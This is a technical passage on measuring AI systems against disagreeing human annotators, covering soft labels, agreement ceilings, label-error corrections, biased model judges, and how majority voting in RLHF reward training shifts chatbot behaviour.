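Suppose five of the ten annotators who split 6–4 were younger and five were older, and that all five younger people but only one older person called the reply harmful. The system that predicts 0.6 matches the pooled answers exactly but describes neither group. Its Manhattan distance from each group's answers is 0.8, which is larger than the overconfident system's distance from the pool.

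A team can find such cases by computing the score separately against each group's answers and reporting the worst result as well as the average. This also works with single labels. For example, either verdict from a safety filter on the tea-for-a-cough reply in DICES would contradict most raters in one education group.

Basile and colleagues describe a polarization index, developed by Sohail Akhtar and colleagues, that compares agreement within groups to agreement between groups for each item. The index is high when members of each group mostly agree with each other but the groups choose different labels. If people disagree as much within groups as between them, the item is contested but not polarized, and separate group scores would add little. Akhtar and colleagues used the index to build a separate gold standard for each group in a hate-speech dataset.

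Group scores have two weaknesses. With only five people per group, the 100% and 20% in the example could easily change with another sample. Basile and colleagues also caution that no set of demographic variables captures what is particular to each annotator. A stricter alternative is to have the system predict each annotator's answer and score each prediction against that person's actual answer.

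### The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks

A shared task is a competition in which teams test their systems on the same data. The first Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) task, in 2021, scored systems against both single and soft labels. Basile and colleagues report that models that allowed for disagreement had the best cross-entropy in nearly all cases. The second LeWiDi task focused on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. Leonardelli (2023), in *SemEval-2023 task 11*, called training on aggregated labels for such tasks "a particularly obvious misrepresentation of the data".

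The 2025 edition dropped single labels. Fifteen teams predicted either the soft label or each annotator's answer. The table compares the best result on each dataset with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer (or distribution of answers) in the training data. Lower scores are better, but the soft-label scores use different scales across datasets, so only scores on the same dataset are comparable.

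| Dataset | Soft label: best | Soft label: baseline | Individual answers: best | Individual answers: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Paraphrases, rated −5 to 5 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (VariErr) | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

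The results for irony are modest. The best system's Manhattan distance of 0.422 means that its estimate of the share of annotators who would see irony was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Some of this error was unavoidable because the dataset has only about five annotators per item. Predicting individual annotators' answers was harder. The best system got 28.9% of them wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and only the winning team beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

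Systems did much better on paraphrases and VariErr, but those datasets were unusually favourable. The same four people annotated everything and explained their answers in writing, and the three leading systems for predicting individuals all used the explanations. An explanation such as "both questions ask the same thing" nearly reveals the label, so success with explanations is weak evidence that a system could predict how people will label items nobody has judged yet.

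The three highest-ranked teams overall first predicted each annotator's answers, then combined those predictions into a soft label. Ignatev, Li and colleagues, who came second, gave a language model examples of each annotator's earlier answers (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025). The winning team also found that such examples helped a great deal, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, did gain from nationality and ethnicity. On balance, a person's past answers seem more useful than their demographic group, which supports Basile and colleagues' caution.

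Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore didn't test whether a system can predict the reactions of someone whose earlier answers it has never seen, as a chatbot would have to do with most new users. It also used only the first-round labels from VariErr, collected before the annotators reviewed their own labels and rejected some. Systems could lose points for failing to predict answers that the annotators later considered wrong.

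### Agreed and contested items

A team that doesn't want to predict distributions can still report separate scores for agreed and contested items. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, did this with UPHELD, a dataset of conversations by professional scriptwriters. Language models continued each conversation from various points. Five annotators then rated how similar each continuation was to the scriptwriter's in content and style, and whether the model's version was reasonable.

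All five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of items, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.33. Subasic and colleagues then checked how well a language model judge agreed with the annotators' most common score for each item.

| Annotators who chose the winning score | Judge rating from 1 to 5 | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| Three or four of five | 0.38 | 0.80 |
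| All five | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The same judge would get a higher overall score on a dataset with more unanimous items, without being any better. A developer who quoted only the 0.93 would be describing the judge's performance on the easiest quarter of the data.

Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of difficulty. They are probably right, but two other things contribute to the gap. First, the winning score is less reliable on contested items. When opinion is closely divided, a panel of five often picks the less common view, so a judge that always chose the more common one would often be marked wrong. Second, annotators agreed most on two kinds of control item, paraphrases of the scriptwriter's own words and random replies, which almost any measure can tell apart. Even ROUGE-L, which only matches shared sequences of words, had a correlation of 0.68 with the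 content ratings on unanimous items, compared with 0.33 on all items.

Scores on contested items can mislead in the opposite direction. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) warns that a system which predicts about 0.5 for everything will do well on them, because the annotators' shares are also near 0.5. Such a system has a cross-entropy of 0.69 on both the 6–4 item, where the minimum is 0.67, and a unanimous item, where the minimum is 0. Reporting the scores for contested and unanimous items separately shows that the system does well only on the contested ones.

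The enthymeme study also uses a rank correlation to check whether the system is most uncertain about the items that divide people most. This check is a useful addition but not a substitute, because it ignores which answer the system favours. If 60% of annotators see harm and the system gives harm a 40% probability, its uncertainty matches their disagreement exactly, but it favours the wrong answer.

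### The right spread for the wrong reasons

A system can predict people's answers without detecting what they were reacting to. Suppose a system has learned only that annotators split about 60–40 on whether replies that mention home remedies are harmful. It will predict their answers very well when a reply suggests tea for a cough. But it will also predict a 60–40 split when a chatbot recommends a herb to a pregnant user for whom it is dangerous, although almost everyone who knew the risk would call that reply harmful. If the test has few such replies, these errors will barely lower the system's score.

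Explanations help only partly. One team that tied for first place in predicting VariErr's soft labels had a language model write 128 explanations for each item, grouped them by meaning and used their variety to estimate how much people would disagree. This approach takes reasons into account, but the model generates them, and the four annotators might have disagreed for different reasons.

A better check is to write pairs of replies that differ in one detail, such as the dose or whether the user is pregnant, and have people judge both. If 60% call the first reply harmful and 95% call the second harmful, the system's prediction should rise by a similar amount. If it stays at 60%, the system was relying on something other than the detail that changed people's judgments.

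## What a standard with low agreement can certify

A system can agree with human labels more often than annotators agree with one another. Suppose that for every item in a yes/no test, 80% of annotators would give one answer and 20% the other. Two annotators chosen at random agree 68% of the time, because both give the common answer on 64% of items (0.8²) and both give the other answer on 4% (0.2²). A system that always gives the common answer matches a random annotator 80% of the time. Yet researchers often treat annotator agreement as a ceiling, the highest score that any system could get against human labels. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this mistaken claim in journal articles, university lectures and slides by a well-known textbook's authors.

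Treating human agreement as a ceiling on system performance can lead a team to abandon a useful test. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, a set of word-similarity ratings collected partly because systems had already matched human agreement on older sets. Those older sets might still have revealed improvements.

Richie and colleagues simulated two annotators to find out when a system can beat human agreement. Each annotator answered yes or no with a probability that depended on one number describing the item. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels, then labelled 100 new items. Kappa averaged 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the model and each annotator. The model did better because it always chose the more likely answer, while the annotators sometimes chose the less likely one.

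They then varied how strict and consistent the annotators were, what information the model had and how random its answers were. The model outperformed human agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. Its lead grew when one annotator was stricter than the other, because it learned a compromise between them. In all eight combinations where it fell short, it lacked information that the annotators used. Richie and colleagues suggest that most older systems also lacked such information, which may be why human agreement seemed to be a ceiling on performance. But an earlier review by Boguslav and Cohen had found 20 real systems that outperformed human agreement.

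### The ceiling for a two-way choice

Agreement does show roughly where the ceiling is. If a share *p* of annotators give the more common answer to an item, no system can match a random annotator more often than *p*. Two annotators agree with probability

A = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for *p* gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With *A* = 0.68, this gives 0.8, as in the example above.

The formula is exact only if every item is equally contested. Suppose instead that annotators are unanimous on 36% of items and evenly split on the other 64%. They still agree 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but the ceiling is also 68%, because no system can average above 50% on the split items.

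These two cases are the extremes. For any mix of items with average agreement *A*, the ceiling is between *A* and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. It is at least *A* because *p* minus an item's agreement equals (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is never negative when *p* is at least one half. It is at most the formula's value because the formula's curve flattens as agreement rises, so for a given *A*, the ceiling is lower when agreement varies between items. For the physicians on HealthBench, who agreed on 77.5% of cases, the ceiling is between 77.5% and 87%.

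This range applies only when the system is scored against one annotator at a time. If it is scored against a majority vote, the ceiling rises with panel size, because larger panels more reliably pick the more common answer.

### GDPval's experts and its automated grader

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could do professional work in 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Because this was expensive, Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8%.

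Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5% below human agreement. If every comparison had a winner, the best possible score under the formula would be between 71% and 82%, so the grader could be 5 to 17 points below it.

However, the experts could also call a tie. The paper's appendix scores a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defines agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. If one grader calls a tie and the other a win, that counts as half an agreement. This measure equals the graders' average agreement on two yes/no questions, whether the model at least tied and whether it won. The two-way range applies to each question and therefore to the average, so the ceiling is still between 71% and 82%.

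Under this scoring, a grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%. The GPT-5 grader covered between half and three-quarters of the distance from 50% to the ceiling. A chance-corrected coefficient would have made that baseline clearer. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha less suitable because the scores are ordered, but both have versions for ordered scores.

The average agreement excludes 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often failed on them or was likely to be unreliable. The grader also agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, which the paper links to evidence that models favour their own answers. The paper still recommends human experts for grading.

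### More labels and few annotators

With more than two labels, the ceiling against a random annotator is still the average share of the most common answer. Researchers can also estimate it from the entropy of the annotators' answers by using Fano's inequality, a result from information theory:

H ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1)

*H* is the entropy in bits, *K* is the number of labels, *e* is the system's error rate, and *h(e)* is the entropy of a two-way split between *e* and 1 − *e*. The smallest *e* that satisfies the inequality is a lower limit on any system's error rate. But Inoshita points out that this limit is looser than the exact one. If annotators split 60–40 between two of three labels, every system must be wrong at least 40% of the time, while Fano's inequality gives a minimum of only about 22%. With two labels, the limits are the same.

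Both calculations need each item's true split, and a few annotators aren't enough to determine it. Suppose 60% of annotators would choose one label for an item and 40% would choose the other. Three annotators will all agree 28% of the time, giving an estimated minimum error of zero. The rest of the time they will split 2–1, giving an estimate of one third. The estimated minimum therefore averages 24% when the true minimum is 40%, so a system that already performs as well as possible appears to have 16 points left to gain.

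Inoshita corrects for this by learning from the whole dataset how often items are nearly unanimous or split and which labels people tend to confuse, then adjusting each item's estimate. He also uses half of each item's annotators to estimate the ceiling and the other half to score the system. Otherwise, the ceiling would partly reflect chance features of the labels used for scoring.

He tested the method on GoEmotions, a set of texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, the minimum error rate was 25.8% without correction and 39.1% with the strongest correction. One classifier's error rate was 38.8%, so it could have a lot of room to improve or none, depending on the correction. Allowing for careless answers lowered the uncorrected minimum to 19.7%.

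Estimates of the share of the classifier's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A true minimum can't exceed the number of errors the classifier made, so Inoshita treats the figure above 100% as a warning sign, not as evidence of superhuman performance. He accepts only claims that hold under the most cautious estimates. The one claim that passed is that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable, which is too weak to show that systems have no room left to improve on the benchmark. It also applies only to the annotators, labels and texts studied, and a system that knew more about the writer might do better.

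### Comparing a system with people fairly

A system usually agrees more with a panel's consensus than two annotators agree with each other, because combining several people's labels removes some of their individual quirks. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judging scientific figures, the model judge came within one point of the human average 93.4% of the time, while two people came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. These figures measure different things, and the paper warns against reading scores against the average as superhuman.

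*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compares a model judge with human raters more fairly. Four people and the judge rated the same 168 images. Weighted kappa averaged 0.531 between pairs of people and ranged from 0.532 to 0.581 between the judge and each person. The judge's kappa against the majority consensus was 0.729, but comparing that with the figure for human pairs would have been misleading. The study therefore also correlated each person's ratings with the average of the other three. Those correlations ranged from 0.587 to 0.657, while the judge's correlation with the average of all four people was 0.698. An average of four is slightly more reliable than an average of three, but this probably accounts for only about 0.02 of the judge's lead. The paper reasonably concludes that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the scores more reliable.

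*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a statistical test. It estimates how often a model is as good as or better than a random annotator, giving the model a larger allowance when the annotators are experts. Many models passed on some datasets, but only one passed on a set of free-text descriptions. A later version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), tests whether replacing some of a panel's human labels with a model's lowers the panel's agreement by more than a set margin. It works even if different people labelled different items. In its experiments, the dataset affected the result more than the model or prompt did, so a judge that passed on one task needs to be tested again on the next.

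Neither test can establish that the labels are correct. *AltRA-Test* acknowledges that its test cannot detect errors the model shares with people. Parity is also easier to reach when the annotators barely agree, because the model then has to match an unreliable standard.

### Label errors shrink differences

The ceilings so far allow for differences of opinion, but labels can also simply be wrong. Suppose every item has a correct yes/no answer and 10% of the gold labels are wrong at random. A system that is right with probability *t* matches the labels when both are right or both are wrong:

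0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.1 + 0.8t

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 86.0% |
| 99% | 89.2% |
| 100% | 90.0% |

The 95% system makes five times as many mistakes as the 99% system, but their measured scores differ by only 3.2 points. A team testing the two systems on separate sets of items would need about six times as many items to detect the difference as it would with perfect labels.

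If 90% of a dataset's labels are correct, a perfect system would score 90%. A higher score would be a bad sign, because a system could reach it only by matching some of the wrong labels. *TamilEOT* (2026) applies this reasoning to a dataset that tests whether systems can tell when a Tamil speaker on the phone has finished talking. One listener checked 197 clips, which gave an estimated label accuracy of 97.1%. The best system scored 86.1%, so label errors were not yet its main limitation. The estimate is rough, because three of the listener's own verdicts turned out to be wrong on a second hearing.

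Errors that aren't random can reverse a ranking. Suppose again that 10% of labels are wrong. One system is wrong on 5% of items, always giving the same wrong answer as the label, so it matches 95% of the labels. A second system is wrong on only 1% of items, at random, but matches 89.2% of the labels, so a developer who trusted the test would pick the less accurate system.

Random label errors distort comparisons between systems less than their rate suggests, provided that all systems are scored against the same labels. A wrong label is wrong for every system, so much of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from another. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether models understand how efficiently code runs, had an estimated label error rate of 16%, but conclusions about systems a few points apart may still be possible. Treating the errors as separate for each system made the comparison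 look 1.8 to 3.0 times as noisy as it was. The cancellation is weaker when annotators grade each chatbot's own replies, because each reply then has its own label and its own chance of error.

### Correlations shrink too

Unreliable ratings also lower a system's correlation with human scores, an effect called attenuation. If the system's scores contain no random error, the correlation becomes:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the human average)

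The true correlation here is the one the team would get with unlimited ratings per item from the same kind of people. Even a perfect system's measured correlation with the ratings therefore can't exceed the square root of their reliability.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tested whether a model could predict how safe streets look to people. One person's rating had a reliability of 0.138. Each image had 7.4 ratings on average, which by the Spearman–Brown formula gives their mean a reliability of 0.54, so even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only about 0.74. The model reached 0.262, about 35% of that, so noise in the ratings explains only part of its low score.

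Dividing 0.262 by 0.74 gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.36. A report should give this figure only alongside the uncorrected correlation, because underestimating the reliability would inflate it. The correction removes only random error. If all the raters judged streets by how wealthy they looked, a model that did the same could have a true correlation of 1.

### Certifying a rare failure

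Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1% of its replies, and annotators flag 90% of the dangerous replies (their sensitivity) and pass 95% of the safe ones (their specificity). In 10,000 replies, they flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. That is 5.85% of all replies, nearly six times the true rate, and most of the flags are mistakes.

If the team knows the annotators' sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards:

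true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is 0.0085/0.85, or exactly 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers.

The correction depends heavily on the specificity when failures are rare:

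| Assumed specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 94% | 0 (the formula gives −0.2%) |
| 95% | 1.0% |
| 96% | 2.2% |

With an uncertainty of one point either way, the team therefore can't tell a chatbot with no dangerous replies from one with twice the expected number. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% or 100% instead of 90% changes the estimate only to 1.1% or 0.9%.

The team needs about 1,800 safe replies with known correct labels to measure a specificity of 95% to within one point. Calibration sets, the items used to measure these error rates, are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often comments by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. Its model judge correctly labeled 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, for a specificity of 96.8%. With so few pairs, the true specificity could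 plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. The study included this uncertainty in its confidence intervals, which is good practice. In the chatbot example, that range of specificity would put the failure rate anywhere from 0 to nearly 6%.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates, and a way to divide the calibration set between the two kinds of item. When failures are rare, nearly all of the calibration set should be safe replies. But they assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements, and they treat the resulting human label as the truth. If the annotators are unreliable, the team needs a better reference, such as a specialist panel or replies with deliberately inserted errors. Other annotators from the same pool can't provide that reference, because they would miss the mistakes they share with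 the original annotators.

Having specialists recheck everything the annotators flagged, which is 585 replies in the example, may be cheaper. If the specialists correctly identify the 90 dangerous ones, dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 90% gives 100 dangerous replies, or 1% of the total, and the team no longer needs to know the specificity. The team still needs a separate estimate of the sensitivity, because the specialists never see the dangerous replies that the annotators missed.

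A test that finds no failures can mislead for the same reason. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model judge that caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of failure in agents that handle transactions for customers. In one deployment, the judge flagged nothing. If annotators flag none of 300 replies, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 1% if they catch every failure, but about 5% if they catch only a fifth. No flags in 30,000 replies would put the limit at 0.05% even at 20% sensitivity, so *Catching One in Five* goes slightly too far in calling a near-zero rate uninformative. But this calculation assumes that the annotators catch a fifth of every kind of failure, and nobody can measure their sensitivity to undiscovered kinds.

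### When a judge is better at grading one system than another

Comparisons between systems are safer than absolute rates if the annotators or judge make the same kinds of mistakes about each system. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for two systems, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), a quantity called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When J is between 0 and 1, the measured gap is smaller than the true gap but in the same direction.

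*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge can rank two models in the wrong order when its error rates differ between them. Fiedler used exam questions with known answers, so he could check the judge's results. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 when it graded Qwen's answers but only 0.09 when it graded Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind.

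Correcting both scores with the same error rates made the comparison worse. Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded zero. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch between the assumed and real error rates. A different method, which used a separate set of human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true gap.

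These judges were language models, but people can have the same problem if they find one chatbot's style easier to assess. The image study described earlier checked for it by comparing the judge's bias across conditions, and found no detectable difference. This supports the study's comparisons, although a small sample can miss a real difference in bias. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system, with confidence intervals, before relying on a shared correction.

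### The astronomy pilot

In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) tested whether AI systems could ask good research questions. The systems saw only astronomy papers published before a cutoff date. A judge then read later papers and decided whether each question had been answered, partly addressed, raised by others but left open, or ignored.

To check the judge, a non-expert and a professional annotation team independently labelled 90 of the questions. The non-expert had worked on a system being tested but did not know which system had written each question. The two gave the same label 41–44% of the time, with a kappa of 0.17. Five model judges agreed with the professional team about as well as the non-expert did, or slightly better, with kappas between 0.17 and 0.26. Mao concludes that no judge, human or model, could be validated against these labels, because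 the human annotators did not agree on a standard.

Two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with each other much more (kappa of 0.60). A team that checked its judge only against another model would have reported 0.60 and greatly overestimated how well the judge matched people.

Mao blames the low agreement on the four labels, which left annotators to decide when a question had been "substantially" answered. This is plausible, since the non-expert marked far fewer questions as ignored than the professionals did. But we can't tell from one non-expert and one professional team how closely two astronomers would have agreed, so the labels might work better with different annotators.

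The study also included a check that did not depend on human agreement. Mao gave the judge each question with papers retrieved for a different question, so the right answer was nearly always "ignored". In 20% of cases, the judge still reported that later research had engaged with the question, compared with 74% when it was given the correct papers. Its answers therefore depended on the evidence, but a reported rate of 20% could mean no real engagement. Teams can build similar controls for other tasks, such as pairing a chatbot's reply with a different user's question and checking whether annotators still call it helpful.

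Mao therefore treats absolute rates as dependent on the rater and relies only on comparisons under the same judge. Systems that searched the literature for conflicting findings and then had a language model turn them into questions had 39% of their questions answered, compared with 15% for a language model working alone. This result held under three judges, none of which reversed any of the study's four main comparisons. But all three judges came from one company, so they may share some biases. The judge's tendency to accept unrelated papers also varied with the kind of question, and was strongest for a set of generic questions about famous results. These unequal errors could distort a comparison even if every judge gave the same ranking.

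### Which claims survive

A standard with low agreement can still show a large average difference between systems. Suppose labels are wrong at random 20% of the time, which shrinks gaps to 60% of their true size. With 500 items per system, the sampling error is about 3 points. A true gap of 20 points would appear as 12, which is easy to detect, but a true gap of 2 points would appear as 1.2, which is smaller than the sampling error. More items would reduce the sampling error but would not remove a bias towards one system, and even a slight bias could be as large as a gap this small.

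A standard with low agreement can also support the claim that a judge is as good as a typical annotator, because that claim requires only that the judge and the annotators undergo the same comparison. The claim justifies replacing one of the annotators with the judge, but not treating the judge's verdicts as correct. Where annotators agree as little as Mao's did, revising the rubric may be better than using either the judge or the annotators.

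A standard with low agreement cannot certify that a system is correct on contested items. On a yes/no test where 90% of items are easy and 10% are contested, a system that guesses on every contested item can still score 95%. Reporting the contested items separately would reveal the guessing only if their labels were reliable, and labels are least reliable on those items. To claim that a system handles contested items well, a team needs evidence other than annotators' votes, such as a laboratory result, a written rule or the later course of a patient's illness.

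A team can't certify a very low failure rate from ordinary labels alone, even if annotators agree on most items. Two annotators with the error rates in the medical example agree on about 90% of replies, but most of their flags are wrong. The team has to recheck the flagged replies or measure the annotators' specificity very precisely. Either way, it also needs to know how many failures the annotators miss.

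### What a report should disclose

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting results from model judges, and most of it applies to human annotators too. James adds that reports on agreement should account for uneven labels, missing annotations and uncertainty in the estimate. Together with the problems above, this suggests that a report should state:

- **Agreement before adjudication:** raw agreement and a chance-corrected coefficient with its confidence interval, how common each label is, and how many labels are missing.
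- **The annotators:** who they were, how many judged each item, and whether the same people judged every system.
- **The reference:** whether the system's score is against single annotators, a majority vote, an average or adjudicated labels. Any human score beside it should use the same kind of reference.
- **The ceiling:** a range instead of a single figure, with the method used to estimate it and any correction for small panels.
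- **Contested items:** scores by level of agreement, as Subasic and colleagues reported them, with the number of items at each level.
- **Error rates:** sensitivity and specificity for each system with confidence intervals, the number of items behind them, and the source of the trusted labels.
- **Corrections:** the raw score as well as the corrected one, and whether the systems shared a calibration set.
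- **Sources of uncertainty:** whether the confidence interval covers the choice of items, the choice of annotators and the calibration set, or only some of these.
- **Exclusions and rechecks:** items left out, such as GDPval's 12 tasks, and how many flagged and unflagged outputs somebody examined again.

If these figures reveal a problem, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result. In the chatbot example, where specificity is known only to within a percentage point, the team could report that the estimated rate of dangerous replies is between 0 and 2.2%, and that they have not shown the rate to be below 1%.

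## What is lost when judgments become training targets

When a developer trains a model on human labels, the rule for settling disagreements affects the model's behaviour as well as its score. For example, a developer might train a safety filter on the earlier reply that six of ten annotators called harmful. The filter predicts the probability that the reply is harmful, and training adjusts this prediction to reduce its cross-entropy against a target. The prediction settles at 0.6 if the target is the soft label, 0.6, but training keeps pushing it towards 1 if the target is the majority label, 1.

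The developer can train toward a soft label without computing one. Ten separate training examples, six marked "harmful" and four marked "safe", have the same average penalty as one example with a target of 0.6. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares these two forms of training and finds that they can settle into different solutions despite sharing a target.

A filter also learns from many similar replies at once. Suppose it has to give the same estimated probability of harm to 1,000 replies because it can't distinguish them, and 60% of people would call each one harmful. With three annotators per reply, about 65% of the majority labels will be "harmful", so training pushes the estimate towards 0.65. With 101 annotators per reply, the estimate ends up near 0.98. If a team trains on majority labels, hiring more annotators can therefore make the filter more overconfident about contested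 replies.

### A reward gap without a limit

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators choose the better of two responses, and the developer fits a reward model, which gives each response a score. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which only the gap between the two scores matters:

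probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the gap between the model's scores for A and B that matches their votes is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer replaces the votes with a majority label, the model is trained to predict that A always wins, which would require an infinite gap. Training therefore keeps widening the gap until the developer stops training or a penalty on large scores limits the gap.

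The gap matters because the chatbot's training amplifies it. In the standard theory, training multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving A instead of B by e^(β × gap), where β is how strongly the developer optimises for reward. If the chatbot initially gives A and B equally often and the gap is 0.41, then after training it gives A 60% of the time with β at 1, 88% with β at 5 and 98% with β at 10. Keeping all the votes in the reward model doesn't guarantee that the chatbot's responses will reflect them. With majority labels, the gap could easily reach 3, and the chatbot would give A 95% of the time even with β at 1.

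### When the votes and the majorities disagree

With three responses, the choice of training labels can change which one ranks first. Suppose 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Share preferring the first response | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | A |
| A or C | 60% | A |
| B or C | 100% | B |

If the developer samples the pairs equally and trains on all the votes, B comes first. Its average win rate is 0.7 (the mean of 0.4 against A and 1 against C), compared with 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, A comes first because it beats both B and C.

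Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled votes ranks responses by their average win rate, which is equivalent to the voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate must equal its actual average win rate, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

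In the example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. From these scores, the model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time. B actually beats A 40% of the time and C every time. The predictions match B's average win rate of 70%, but both individual rates are wrong. A single score per response cannot reproduce all three pairwise results, so some information is lost even though the developer used every vote.

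Both winners are defensible. A would beat either alternative in a direct vote but is the last choice of 40% of annotators, while nobody ranks B last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes every such training method as an implicit rule for collective decisions. A developer who uses majority voting has chosen one of these rules, even if they regard it as routine data cleaning.

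The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer compares. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. If the chatbot had generated three near-copies of C, B's average win rate would rise to 0.85 while A's stayed at 0.6. Halpern and colleagues warn about this because language models readily produce many versions of the same answer. Annotators can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A falsely ranked B last, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

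Neither method recovers how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose reading about the grant is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and minus 1 point to everyone else. Mentioning it gains 1.2 points per user on average, but 80% of users vote against it. They prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. To measure average benefit, developers have to ask a different question, such as how useful each response is.

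### Whose views disappear

Majority voting removes some annotators' judgments far more often than others'. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared each annotator's labels with the majority's. In a set of texts labelled for emotion, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label for disgust. Disgust is rare in that dataset, which tends to lower kappa, so this figure may overstate how much they disagreed with the majority.

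In a dataset labelled for sentiment, average agreement with the majority was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. This difference was statistically significant, but differences by gender and political affiliation were not. Agreement varied much more among individuals within each racial group, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. Adding annotators from a neglected group would therefore help only partly, because many outvoted annotators belong to well-represented groups.

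More recent work shows that which groups lose out depends on who does the labelling. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, concludes that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. In DICES, however, Oesterling and colleagues found that a model trained on majority labels came closest to the judgments of women, white people, Generation Z and college graduates, each the largest group in its category.

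Oesterling and colleagues propose adding to the majority's rules about what is unsafe the rules of smaller groups. But the added rules can only make a model stricter, so they could not represent the view of annotators with less education, who mostly considered the reply that suggested tea for a cough safe.

### Reward models on contested pairs

In theory, a reward model trained on all the votes should give similar scores to the two responses in a contested pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverging Preferences* on two sets of paired responses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. Most of these disagreements were about things like length, format or an unclear request. Errors in the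 responses contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

One of their reward models learned to predict helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, using aggregated labels from HelpSteer2. The average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on the better one and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 for contested pairs, and 1.34 when annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. On average, then, the model clearly favored one response even when annotators strongly disagreed about which was better.

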